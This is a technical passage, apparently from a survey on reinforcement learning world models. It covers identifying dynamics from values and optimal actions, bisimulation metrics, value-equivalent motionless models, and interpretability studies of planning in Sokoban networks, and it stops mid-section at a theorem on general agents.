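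$$(I-\gamma\tilde P_\pi)^{-1}R=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

Multiplying on the right by $R^{-1}$ and inverting both sides gives $I-\gamma\tilde P_\pi=I-\gamma P_\pi$, so $\tilde P_\pi=P_\pi$ if $\gamma$ is not zero. Repeating this for each policy that always takes the same action fixes the whole transition table. A spanning set of rewards therefore rules out every model except the true one, which a single reward does not do.

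For a fixed policy, values are linear in the reward, so a task whose reward is a weighted sum of earlier ones rules out no further models. A constant reward also rules out none, because its value is the same in every model. So nine well-chosen tasks are enough in the 10-state world.

In the three-room house, two tasks are enough to rule out every wrong model. When the only task rewarded being in the hall, a model that sent the robot from the hall to the study instead of the kitchen was as good as the true one. A second task gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in the kitchen. If the robot always takes action $a$ in the hall, the hall's value for this task is 2.65 in the true model and 0 in the wrong one. The rewards for the hall and the kitchen, together with a constant, form a basis for functions of the three rooms, so no wrong model can match the true values for both tasks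 under every policy.

Adding policies or changing the discount factor cannot always substitute for adding rewards. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that for any number of states from four upwards, some worlds cannot be identified with any single state reward, even from the values of all policies at all discount factors. For example, suppose a robot on a landing moves at random into one of three rooms and stays there for ever. The value of being on the landing depends only on the average reward of the room the robot will enter, and many different sets of probabilities give the same average. A second task that gives reward in only one of the rooms would reveal how often the robot enters that room.

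### What a handful of tasks leaves open

An agent with many goals usually follows a different policy for each one, whereas the calculation above held the policy fixed while the reward changed. Letcher and colleagues study this case. They assume that an observer knows the agent's policy, reward and action values for each goal. The action value $Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected return for goal $g$ from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the policy for that goal. With rewards paid on arrival in a state, each goal gives one equation for each row of the table:

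$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s')+\gamma v_g(s')\big]=Q_g(s,a).$$

If the rewards span all functions of the state, these equations determine the table for almost every choice of policies and all but finitely many discount factors. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state example where the equations fail to determine the table only at a discount factor of $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71. There are no exceptions if the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

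In the 10-state world, each row has nine free numbers, and each independent goal removes one from every row. If all the probabilities are positive, one goal leaves 320 dimensions in the set of possible models, five leave 160 and nine leave none. The number of dimensions falls at the same steady rate as before.

Knowing the world's structure can narrow the choice much faster. If an observer knows that every action has a single certain outcome, one goal is generally enough. The next state must be the one whose bracketed quantity equals $Q_g(s,a)$, and usually only one state qualifies. Ties can occur, as in a maze with a single rewarded exit, where squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. Letcher and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to the rewards removes such ties. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) also covers deterministic worlds,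 and derives the dynamics from one value function if values change quickly enough from state to state. In the intermediate case, where an action can lead to at most $N$ different states, $N-1$ generic goals are enough if the observer knows which states are possible, and $2N-1$ if not.

Letcher and colleagues tested these predictions on three versions of the 68-square Four Rooms grid, with 4 actions in each square. They trained agents on some of the possible goals, worked out a transition table from the agents' values, and used it to plan for two new goals.

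- With deterministic moves and slightly noisy rewards, one training goal was enough to recover the table exactly.
- In a windy version, half of all moves went off at a right angle to the intended direction. Four goals gave plans within about 1% of the best possible return. For this test the researchers supplied the fact that the agent can only stay put or move to a neighbouring square.
- In the last version, four squares sent the agent to a random square in the opposite room. Twenty goals gave plans within about 0.1% of the best return.

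The last result is much better than you would expect from counting equations. The table has 18,224 free numbers, and 20 goals would ordinarily leave 12,784 of them undetermined. One likely reason is that all moves from the other 64 squares were deterministic. When a true row puts all its probability on one state, most changes to it would require negative probabilities, which the method did not allow. Counting equations is therefore unreliable for worlds with little randomness, though it remains accurate where every transition is possible.

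Four goals were also enough in Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm with continuous and deterministic motion. All four goals concerned the fingertip's position, but the recovered model was good enough to plan for a target velocity. Here too the researchers fitted a deterministic model, so they had already excluded most alternative models.

### When only the best actions are known

An observer may see an agent's choices without knowing the values behind them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers the environment's dynamics from the policies of agents that can pursue many multi-step goals. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, considers an observer who knows the optimal actions for every possible reward of a given form. What the observer can learn from these actions varies with what the reward can depend on.

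Tasks whose rewards depend only on the current state can leave the choice of model almost as wide as before. Suppose there are two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. From either room, $a$ is more likely than $b$ to lead to the kitchen. Then $a$ is optimal everywhere if the kitchen has the higher reward, and $b$ is if the hall does. Every model with this ordering gives the same optimal actions for every state reward. Even infinitely many such tasks therefore leave all four transition probabilities free to vary within the ordering, although numerical values from a single task would have determined them.

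Rewards that depend on both the state and the action reveal more about the model, because they can offset one action's advantage over another until the choice changes. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all such rewards determine exactly how much better each action is than each alternative under any deterministic policy. But if all the transition probabilities are positive, a family of models with $n(n-1)$ dimensions remains, where $n$ is the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, 90 of the original 360 dimensions remain.

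An example with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, shows how a wrong model can still lead to the right actions. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose that from either room, $a$ leads to the kitchen with probability 0.8 and $b$ with probability 0.2. In a rival model, these probabilities are 0.44 and 0.11 from the hall, and 0.94 and 0.61 from the kitchen. The choice of action then changes the chance of reaching the kitchen by 0.33 instead of 0.6, a reduction by a factor of 0.55. But the robot in this model also tends to stay where it is, which multiplies the difference in value between the rooms by exactly $1/0.55$. The two changes cancel for every policy and every state-action reward. Planning with the rival model therefore always gives the right action, although the model is not value equivalent because it gets the values wrong.

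A reward that also depends on the next state can distinguish the rival model from the true world. For example, the robot could receive 1 if $a$ takes it from the hall to the kitchen, $-4$ if $a$ leaves it in the hall, and 0 otherwise. In the true world, the expected reward of $a$ is $0.8-0.2\times4=0$, so the two actions are equally good. In the rival model, it is $0.44-0.56\times4=-1.8$, so only $b$ is optimal in the hall. Batra proves that rewards of this kind identify the whole transition table if every state offers at least two actions. In a state with only one action, there is no choice to observe, so an error there can sometimes remain hidden.

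These results assume optimal actions for every reward in an infinite class, but real agents have a finite list of tasks. Batra leaves open how much of the remaining family a finite set of rewards could eliminate, even if the observer could choose each reward after seeing the agent's response to the previous one.

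## Which states can an agent safely treat as the same?

Another way to simplify a model is to use a state abstraction, a rule for treating several states as one. A delivery robot whose reward never depends on the vase, for example, can use one state for "at the fork, vase intact" and "at the fork, vase broken". Merging states goes wrong when they require different actions or lead to different futures, so a designer needs a test for which states are safe to merge.

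One of the strictest tests is bisimulation, which comes from the study of concurrent processes. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted it to MDPs. A division of the states into blocks is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same block satisfy two conditions for every action $a$:

$$r(s,a)=r(t,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a)\ \text{ for every block } C.$$

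The two states must lead to each block with the same probability, but not necessarily to the same states within it. The blocks then form a smaller MDP, and any policy that is optimal there is also optimal in the original. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) describes a grid world with an exact copy stacked on top, where each move has a 50% chance of taking the agent to the other level. The copy doubles the number of states, but bisimulation merges each square with its twin. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no details would multiply the number of states by 1,024, and bisimulation would merge all the states that differ only in those details.

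### Finding the blocks

Putting every state in its own block also satisfies the definition, so the useful bisimulation is the coarsest one. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find it by adapting an algorithm for simplifying automata. The method starts with all states in one block and splits a block only when its states violate one of the conditions.

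Suppose the delivery robot starts at a fork, F. A left turn puts it on the short route, through squares S1 and S2, and a right turn puts it on the long route, through L1, L2 and L3. Both routes end at the door, D, where the robot stays. On either route, both actions move the robot forward. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it arrives at the door, and it breaks the vase on the way from S1 to S2. There are seven positions, and the vase is either intact or broken, so there are 14 states.

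| Step | Blocks (each position covers both conditions of the vase) |
|---|---|
| Start | {F, S1, S2, L1, L2, L3, D} |
| Split by reward | {S2, L3}, {F, S1, L1, L2, D} |
| Split by the chance of reaching each block | {S2, L3}, {S1, L2}, {F, L1, D} |
| Split again | {S2, L3}, {S1, L2}, {F}, {L1}, {D} |
| Split again | No change |

Only S2 and L3 give an immediate reward, so they separate from the rest. S1 and L2 separate next because they lead directly to that rewarded block. L1, the fork and the door then separate from one another, because L1 always leads to the block containing S1 and L2, the fork does so only if the robot turns left, and the door never does. The final model has five states. It omits the vase and merges S2 with L3, although they are in different parts of the house.

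A penalty for breaking the vase would produce seven blocks instead. The model would distinguish an intact vase from a broken one only at the fork and at S1, because the robot can no longer break it from the other squares. Bisimulation therefore keeps a detail only in states where that detail can still affect a reward.

### From the full dynamics to the best action

A less strict test lets an agent merge more states. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise an ordering of five kinds of abstraction that they published in 2006. They give guarantees for planning in the smaller MDP that merging produces and for Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the state the agent reached.

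| What merged states must have in common | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each block (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal values of all actions | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
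| Best action only | Can fail | Can converge to a worse policy |

Two landings in a house illustrate the difference between keeping the dynamics and keeping only the values. From the first landing, the robot enters a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. From the second, it is equally likely to enter a room that gives 1 per step or a room that gives nothing. The robot stays forever in whichever room it enters. If its actions have no effect and the discount factor is 0.9, each landing has a value of 4.5 under every policy. An abstraction that keeps only action values can merge the landings, but bisimulation cannot because they lead to rooms with different rewards.

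The ordering holds only if "every policy" means every policy that acts the same way in merged states. Otherwise, a policy that stops permanently when the vase breaks would give different values to two states that bisimulation merges.

An agent that merges states with the same optimal action values ignores how those states would differ under a worse policy. If it only requires the best action and its value to match, it also loses the values of the other actions in each state. Q-learning then estimates the value of an inferior action as an average over the merged states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. These weights change with the agent's behaviour, so the estimates may never settle. According to Walsh and his co-authors, the estimates do settle if the behaviour policy is fixed.

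The coarsest abstraction can be enough for acting but not for planning. Suppose the robot can turn left to a customer who pays 0.2 or right to one who pays 1, and turning left earns it an extra 0.1. At either customer's door, the best action is to ring the bell. A robot that already knows the best policy can merge the two doors, since "turn right at the fork, then ring the bell" still works perfectly. But if a planner merges them, both turns lead to the same state, with some value $v$ between 0.2 and 1. The left turn then appears to be worth $0.1+0.9v$ and the right turn $0.9v$, so the planner chooses left. It gets $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$ instead of the 0.9 it would get by turning right. Q-learning fails for the same reason, though Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over policies directly may still work.

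In one example, an agent moves around a grid in which each state also has a colour and a counter. The model needs the agent's two coordinates and the colour to preserve the optimal action values. It needs only the two coordinates to preserve the best action and its value, and only one coordinate to preserve the best action alone. However, planning with just that one coordinate produces a suboptimal policy.

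The coarser abstractions are also harder to find. A designer can compute a bisimulation from the model alone, but has to solve the problem before grouping states by their optimal values. That can still be worthwhile if the designer then reuses the abstraction on many related tasks, as Walsh and colleagues do.

Proper value equivalence requires two models to give each policy the same value function, so it belongs with the abstractions that preserve action values under every policy. If merged states have the same action values under every policy, we can average their dynamics with any weights and the smaller model will still give the right values. Proper value equivalence also allows a model to have different transitions without merging any states, as in the model in which the shuttling robot never moves.

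### When states are almost equivalent

Exact bisimulation is brittle. Suppose that when the vase is broken, the robot has a 1% chance of slipping on the shards at S2 and staying where it is. Even a one-in-a-billion chance would split the five blocks into seven. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that transition probabilities usually come from experiments or rough estimates, so small errors can separate states that are really equivalent. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, turn to approximate abstractions because exact ones give no savings in environments where no two situations are exactly alike.

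Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In the form that later papers use, it is

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big\{|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of rearranging one probability distribution into another when moving a unit of probability from $s'$ to $t'$ costs $d(s',t')$. The definition refers to itself, but we can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they converge. Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and otherwise the distance limits how much their optimal values can differ:

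$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t).$$

The expected rewards for S2 with and without the shards differ by 0.01. One per cent of the probability also has to move between S2 and the door, which are almost exactly 1 apart, adding about 0.009 after discounting. The distance is therefore 0.019, small enough for a designer to merge the states. The true difference in value is only 0.001, because a slip only delays the reward by a step. The smaller reward now and the better position afterwards nearly cancel, but the metric adds them as two separate differences. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* gives the first regret bounds for policies that a planner derives from approximate bisimulations.

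The metric takes a lot of computation. Each round requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. The Four Rooms grid, with 68 squares and 4 actions, requires 9,112 problems per round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it takes 44 rounds to get within 0.01 of the correct distances.

The metric is also pessimistic, because it takes the maximum over all actions, including ones no sensible agent would choose. In an example from Castro, two states both have an optimal value of $10K$, where $K$ is some reward, but the best action is $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other. The metric compares $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$, so it puts the states $10K$ apart. Since $K$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the metric's bound on the difference between the two optimal values, even though they are equal.

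Castro's on-policy metric considers only what happens under a particular policy $\pi$:

$$d_\pi(s,t)=|r_\pi(s)-r_\pi(t)|+\gamma\,W_{d_\pi}\big(P_\pi(\cdot\mid s),P_\pi(\cdot\mid t)\big),$$

where $r_\pi$ and $P_\pi$ are averages over the policy's choices of action. This distance limits the difference between the two states' values under $\pi$. If $\pi$ is optimal in the example above, the distance is zero. When transitions and the policy are deterministic, the Wasserstein term is just the distance between the two next states, so there is no transport problem to solve. Castro used this to train neural networks that estimate distances in large or continuous MDPs.

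### Learning the metric from images

An agent that sees through a camera has to work out which parts of the image matter. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2021) introduced deep bisimulation for control, which trains an encoder to turn each image into a short code. Training pushes the distance between two codes towards the on-policy bisimulation distance between the corresponding states. The method assumes Gaussian transitions, which gives a simple formula for a version of the Wasserstein distance. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks whose backgrounds were replaced with moving distractors and natural videos. A moving background affects neither the reward nor the robot's movements, so two images that differ only in the background should receive the same code.

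Later methods compute the distances differently. MICo (2021) compares independently sampled next states instead of solving a transport problem, and SimSR (2022) measures the angle between codes. Neither reliably helped. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added each to DrQ-v2, a standard method for learning control from images, and tested them on nine tasks. Each version scored below plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine.

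Zhang and colleagues blame this partly on the on-policy metric's use of average rewards. Suppose a policy chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ with equal probability in each of two states. In one state, $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 and $a_2$ gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. If a third state always gives 0.5, all three states have the same average reward, and the distance between any two of them is zero. An encoder trained on these distances would get no signal to separate the first two states, even though the agent should act differently in them.

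Their revised metric compares the rewards for each pair of actions and then averages the differences, which gives 0.5 for the two states instead of 0. (It also gives 0.5 for either state compared with itself.) They also let the relative weight of immediate rewards and later differences adjust during training. With these changes, MICo beat plain DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. The gain was largest on Reacher Hard, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a small target:

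| Method | Score on Reacher Hard, original metric | Revised metric |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 alone | 572 | – |
| DrQ-v2 with MICo | 307 | 963 |
| DrQ-v2 with SimSR | 95 | 857 |

The averages for MICo and SimSR come from only three training runs each, and some of the margins elsewhere are small. Both revised methods also beat Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model that reconstructs the images, on six of the nine tasks but lost to it on the other three, so discarding irrelevant detail does not always help.

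A more basic failure occurs when rewards are rare. If differences in later states have weight $\gamma$, on-policy distances are at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference in reward, or ten times that difference when $\gamma=0.9$. A robot that has never reached the door has seen no rewards, so all its distances shrink to zero and the encoder learns to give every image the same code. The robot has to tell positions apart to find the door, even though these distances are correct for its current policy, under which every state is worth nothing.

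Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, address this by replacing the observed rewards with predictions that include random noise. They prove that the noise keeps the distances above zero on average. But the noise carries no information about which differences between states matter. That information probably comes from the predictor's training targets, which sum rewards over several steps and so distinguish states that are a few steps from a reward.

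The method also uses the metric to reward the agent for exploring. It succeeded 87.9% of the time on Stick-pull and 98.4% on Push-back, two robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, and did better than all the methods Liang and colleagues compared it with. The exploration bonus accounts for part of this success. Without it, predicted rewards still worked better than real ones on most of the three tasks where they compared the two. They also tested the bonus alone in mazes without rewards. The agent visited 87% of one square maze, compared with 71% for the next-best method, but in a maze with bottlenecks it led by only 47% to 46%.

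Learning from a fixed dataset causes a different problem. The distance between two states depends on the distance between the states that follow them. If the dataset has no transitions from those later states, the agent can't use it to correct a wrong estimate of their distance, and the error carries over to the estimate for the earlier states. An agent that collects its own data can visit the later states and observe what happens.

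In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) train a model on fixed datasets without estimating distances. The model predicts reward and the next code directly from the current code, matching the two conditions in the definition of bisimulation. Their planner chooses between skills, each of which controls the agent for a fixed number of steps. They prove that a bisimulation for a set of skills is also a bisimulation for longer skills made by chaining them. The coarsest bisimulation for the longer skills therefore merges at least as many states, and sometimes more.

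In a test with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, a code of at most 56 bits used with 20-step skills accounted for 98% of the variation in the robot's position, while a 121-bit code used with 5-step skills accounted for 90%. The codes for longer skills contained less about joint angles and velocities because the skills themselves handle the details of walking. How much a planner has to model therefore depends on which decisions it leaves to something else.

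On six tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals after learning from fixed data, the bisimulation method succeeded 60.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.3% for the best of six model-free methods. It did best on one maze, with 95%, but succeeded only 25% of the time on a cube-moving task, compared with 68% for the best rival.

### What bisimulation keeps

A model can give every policy the right value and still be far from the real world by the standard of bisimulation. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the metric to states in two different MDPs and prove that the distance still limits the difference in optimal value. We can therefore use it to compare the real shuttling robot, which earns 1 whenever it leaves the hall, with the model in which the robot never moves and earns 0.526 per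 step in the hall. Let $x$ be the distance from the real hall to the model's hall, and $y$ the distance from the real kitchen to the model's hall. With a discount factor of 0.9,

$$x=|1-0.526|+0.9y,\qquad y=|0-0.526|+0.9x,$$

so $x$ is about 4.99. Yet both the real hall and the model's hall are worth 5.26, so the difference in value is zero. Bisimulation keeps track of when rewards arrive and which states lead to them, whereas proper value equivalence keeps only the discounted total.

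This extra information is useful if the task changes. A bisimulation model has the right probability of reaching each block, so it gives the right Bellman update for any function that is constant within blocks, even one that is not the value of any policy for the current task. An agent can therefore plan with the same model for any new reward that depends only on the action and the block. If a new task penalised time spent in the room that pays nothing, a bisimulation model would show that only one of the two landings carries that risk, whereas a model that had merged the landings because their values were equal could not. Neither model would help with a new reward for keeping the vase intact, because the vase was irrelevant to the original reward and so was not recorded. The designer would have to split the full set of states again.

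## Can an agent act perfectly with no model of how the world changes?

An agent whose task will never change can choose the best action every time, even if it plans with a model in which nothing ever moves.

Let $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ be the state and action values under an optimal policy. Now build a model in which every action leaves the state exactly as it was and earns the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma V^*(s).$$

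For any policy $\pi$, this model's Bellman update of $V^*$ is

$$(\tilde T_\pi V^*)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[Q^*(s,a)-\gamma V^*(s)+\gamma V^*(s)\big]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a),$$

which is also the true update. The motionless model is therefore value equivalent to the real world for all policies and the single function $V^*$.

Planning with this model also finds an optimal action. Because the model's state never changes, the best plan is to repeat the action with the highest reward. Each action's reward is its $Q^*$ value minus $\gamma V^*(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so this action also has the highest $Q^*$. Repeating it earns $(1-\gamma)V^*(s)$ per step, for a discounted total of $V^*(s)$.

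### Where the motionless model goes wrong

Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left into a room that gives a reward of 1 per step or right into a room that gives 0.8 per step, and it stays in whichever room it enters. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 8. The model's rewards at the fork are then $10-9=1$ for left and $8-9=-1$ for right. In the model, always turning left is correctly worth 10, but always turning right is worth −10 instead of its true value of 8.

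The robot loses 2 by turning right instead of left. In the real house it loses this once, because it then leaves the fork. In the model it is back at the fork after every step and loses 2 again, for a total loss of 20.

The model can also overestimate a policy's value. Suppose the left-hand room has a back door to the street, where there is no reward. A policy that turns left and then walks straight out is worth 1, but the model values it at 10 at the fork, because in the model the robot never reaches the back door. These errors don't mislead a planner that only looks for the best policy, since no policy in the model is worth more than $V^*$. They matter when someone needs the value of another policy. For example, if the left-hand door is locked, the fork is worth 8, but the model values it at −10.

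Any other transitions would have worked as well. For an arbitrary table $\tilde P$, the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

gives the right update of $V^*$ and the right optimal actions. A model in which every action leads straight to the street, for instance, needs rewards of 10 and 8 at the fork. This follows from a known correspondence between rewards and action values. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) writes it as $r=(I-\gamma P_\pi)Q$, where $P_\pi$ gives the transitions between state-action pairs under a fixed policy, and *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves a version for agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their choices random. Both methods apply the formula to real transitions, to learn from people's preferences or an expert's demonstrations, but the algebra works for any transitions.

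The trick works only if the rewards can be invented. If the model must give the true immediate rewards at the fork, 1 and 0.8, then the right turn is worth $0.8+0.9\times10=9.8$ in a motionless world instead of 8. A designer who measures rewards separately would therefore reject the motionless model.

### Does it deserve the name "model"?

Writing down the motionless model requires $Q^*$, so it saves no work. But a model-free agent that has learned a table of action values can build such a model from it. Any table $Q$, even a badly wrong one, defines a motionless model with rewards $Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s,a')$, and planning in that model returns the actions the table rates highest. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes a similar point about *IQ-Learn*, where any action values define a reward consistent with them by construction. This consistency is therefore no evidence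 that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

A policy with no values attached can be treated in much the same way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) pairs a policy with a reward of 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for every other action. A planner that looks only at immediate reward then reproduces the policy exactly. The paper calls such pairings degenerate.

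The motionless model satisfies the definition of value equivalence, but that definition requires very little when there is only one function to update. The model wrongly predicts that actions change nothing. It does give the correct total reward for taking an action and then behaving optimally, but the action-value table already contained that. Calling the table a world model gives the agent no new ability, and the agent still could not work out what to do if the rewards changed.

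People can attribute a model to almost any behaviour. *General agents contain world models* notes that one may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, though an agent clearly doesn't need to learn a world model to act at random.

### Using the world instead of a model

Brooks (1991) made a well-known argument in robotics for doing without models. *Intelligence Without Representation* rejected the usual design, in which separate modules pass representations of the world to one another. Brooks instead built robots from independent activities that ran in parallel, each connected directly to perception and action, and these robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices. *General agents contain world models* summarises Brooks's view as the claim that the world is its own best model. A robot that can see a vase does not need to remember where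 the vase is, and looking again can correct a mistake that a stored map would preserve.

But this slogan stretches the meaning of "model". An agent can use a model to find out what an action would do before taking it, whereas the robot has to break the vase to learn from the world that it is fragile. If the world counts as a model of itself, every agent has a perfect model, and the word no longer distinguishes one agent from another. The word also becomes too broad if a critic of Brooks argues that the robots' wiring must be an implicit model of offices because it suits them so well. By that standard, even a regulator that always gives the same response can be a model.

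Brooks's approach is most convincing when the agent can look again and recover from its mistakes, and less convincing when one wrong action can ruin everything that follows.

### Present, represented or used

The claim that an agent "has" a world model can mean any of three things, each of which requires separate evidence: that its policy contains information about the environment, that something inside the agent represents this information, or that the agent uses it to plan.

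An observer can show that an agent has information about how the world changes using only the agent's choices across many goals, though an agent with only immediate goals need not reveal any. *General agents contain world models* recovers transition probabilities from such choices, and states that this proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, an agent could consist of a huge table listing the right action for every goal in every situation. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, even though no entry in the table describes a transition and the agent only looks up actions.

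Researchers often look for a representation by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. But a probe can add representational power of its own, so it may work out the answer itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) avoids probes for this reason.

A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use in its decisions. In one experiment, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) asked language models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal before the model named it. The probes did fairly well on two of the models, with F1 scores near 0.6. (An F1 score combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But the features they found appeared to lack the causal effect on the chosen word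 that planning would require, and the researchers concluded that planning was unlikely. To show that an agent uses a representation, researchers have to change it and check that the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### Planning inside a model-free network

Researchers have done this most thoroughly for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban also has far too many possible boards for an agent to store a value for each one.

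Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. Its memory is laid out like the board, and the best all-round version updates that memory three times before each move. Nothing in its design simulates or searches through moves. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of the test levels, while three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Forcing it to wait a few steps before its first move raised its success on harder levels by about 5%.

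Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, but complicated learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

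The researchers first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A probe given the network's activity at just one square did far better than one given the board directly, so the probe was not solving the puzzle itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, these routes matched its later actions more closely.

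Next they changed the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as chosen. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. As a control, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

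| Layer edited | Agent's own route changed | Random control | Box's route changed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls varied widely from one probe to another, but the gap in the third layer is hard to explain unless the network acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, mostly examples where it forms a plan for one route, abandons it and finds another. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to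 plan in a generic environment.

AI agents have since rediscovered much of this. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but no web access. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, though they did better at probing the network than at changing its plans. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other research systems using the same models recovered less than 20%.

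Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan in another DRC network can be read directly from individual channels of its memory, without probes. Each of these path channels stands for a direction, and high activity at a square means that the agent or a box will move that way from there. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for the agent's own moves changed its next action as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

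They also worked out how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, and these weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it, so another can replace it. When two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four more networks that they trained separately. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

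One could still rewrite this agent's choices as a motionless model, because doing so requires only its action values or its policy. However, the agent's weights contain part of a real transition model, which it uses to plan. The task still shapes that model. Every move slightly reduces the agent's reward, but the path channels do not record this penalty. The agent favours short routes anyway, because they usually link a box to a target before longer ones do.

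## Which abilities force an agent to learn how its world works?

An agent with one fixed task can store which actions to take without modeling the dynamics that make them the right ones, but an agent that has to pursue many different goals has less freedom to do this. *General agents contain world models* proves that if such an agent does well enough on enough multi-step goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

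### The theorem

The environment is an MDP without a reward or a discount factor. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness.

A simple goal requires something to happen now, on the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, such as "eventually enter the kitchen, then press the switch on the next step". It can also consist of several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

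An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every composite goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. This makes $\delta$ a cap on normalised regret. The theorem is that for any $n>1$, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

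The guarantee gets tighter as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals.

### How a choice reveals a probability

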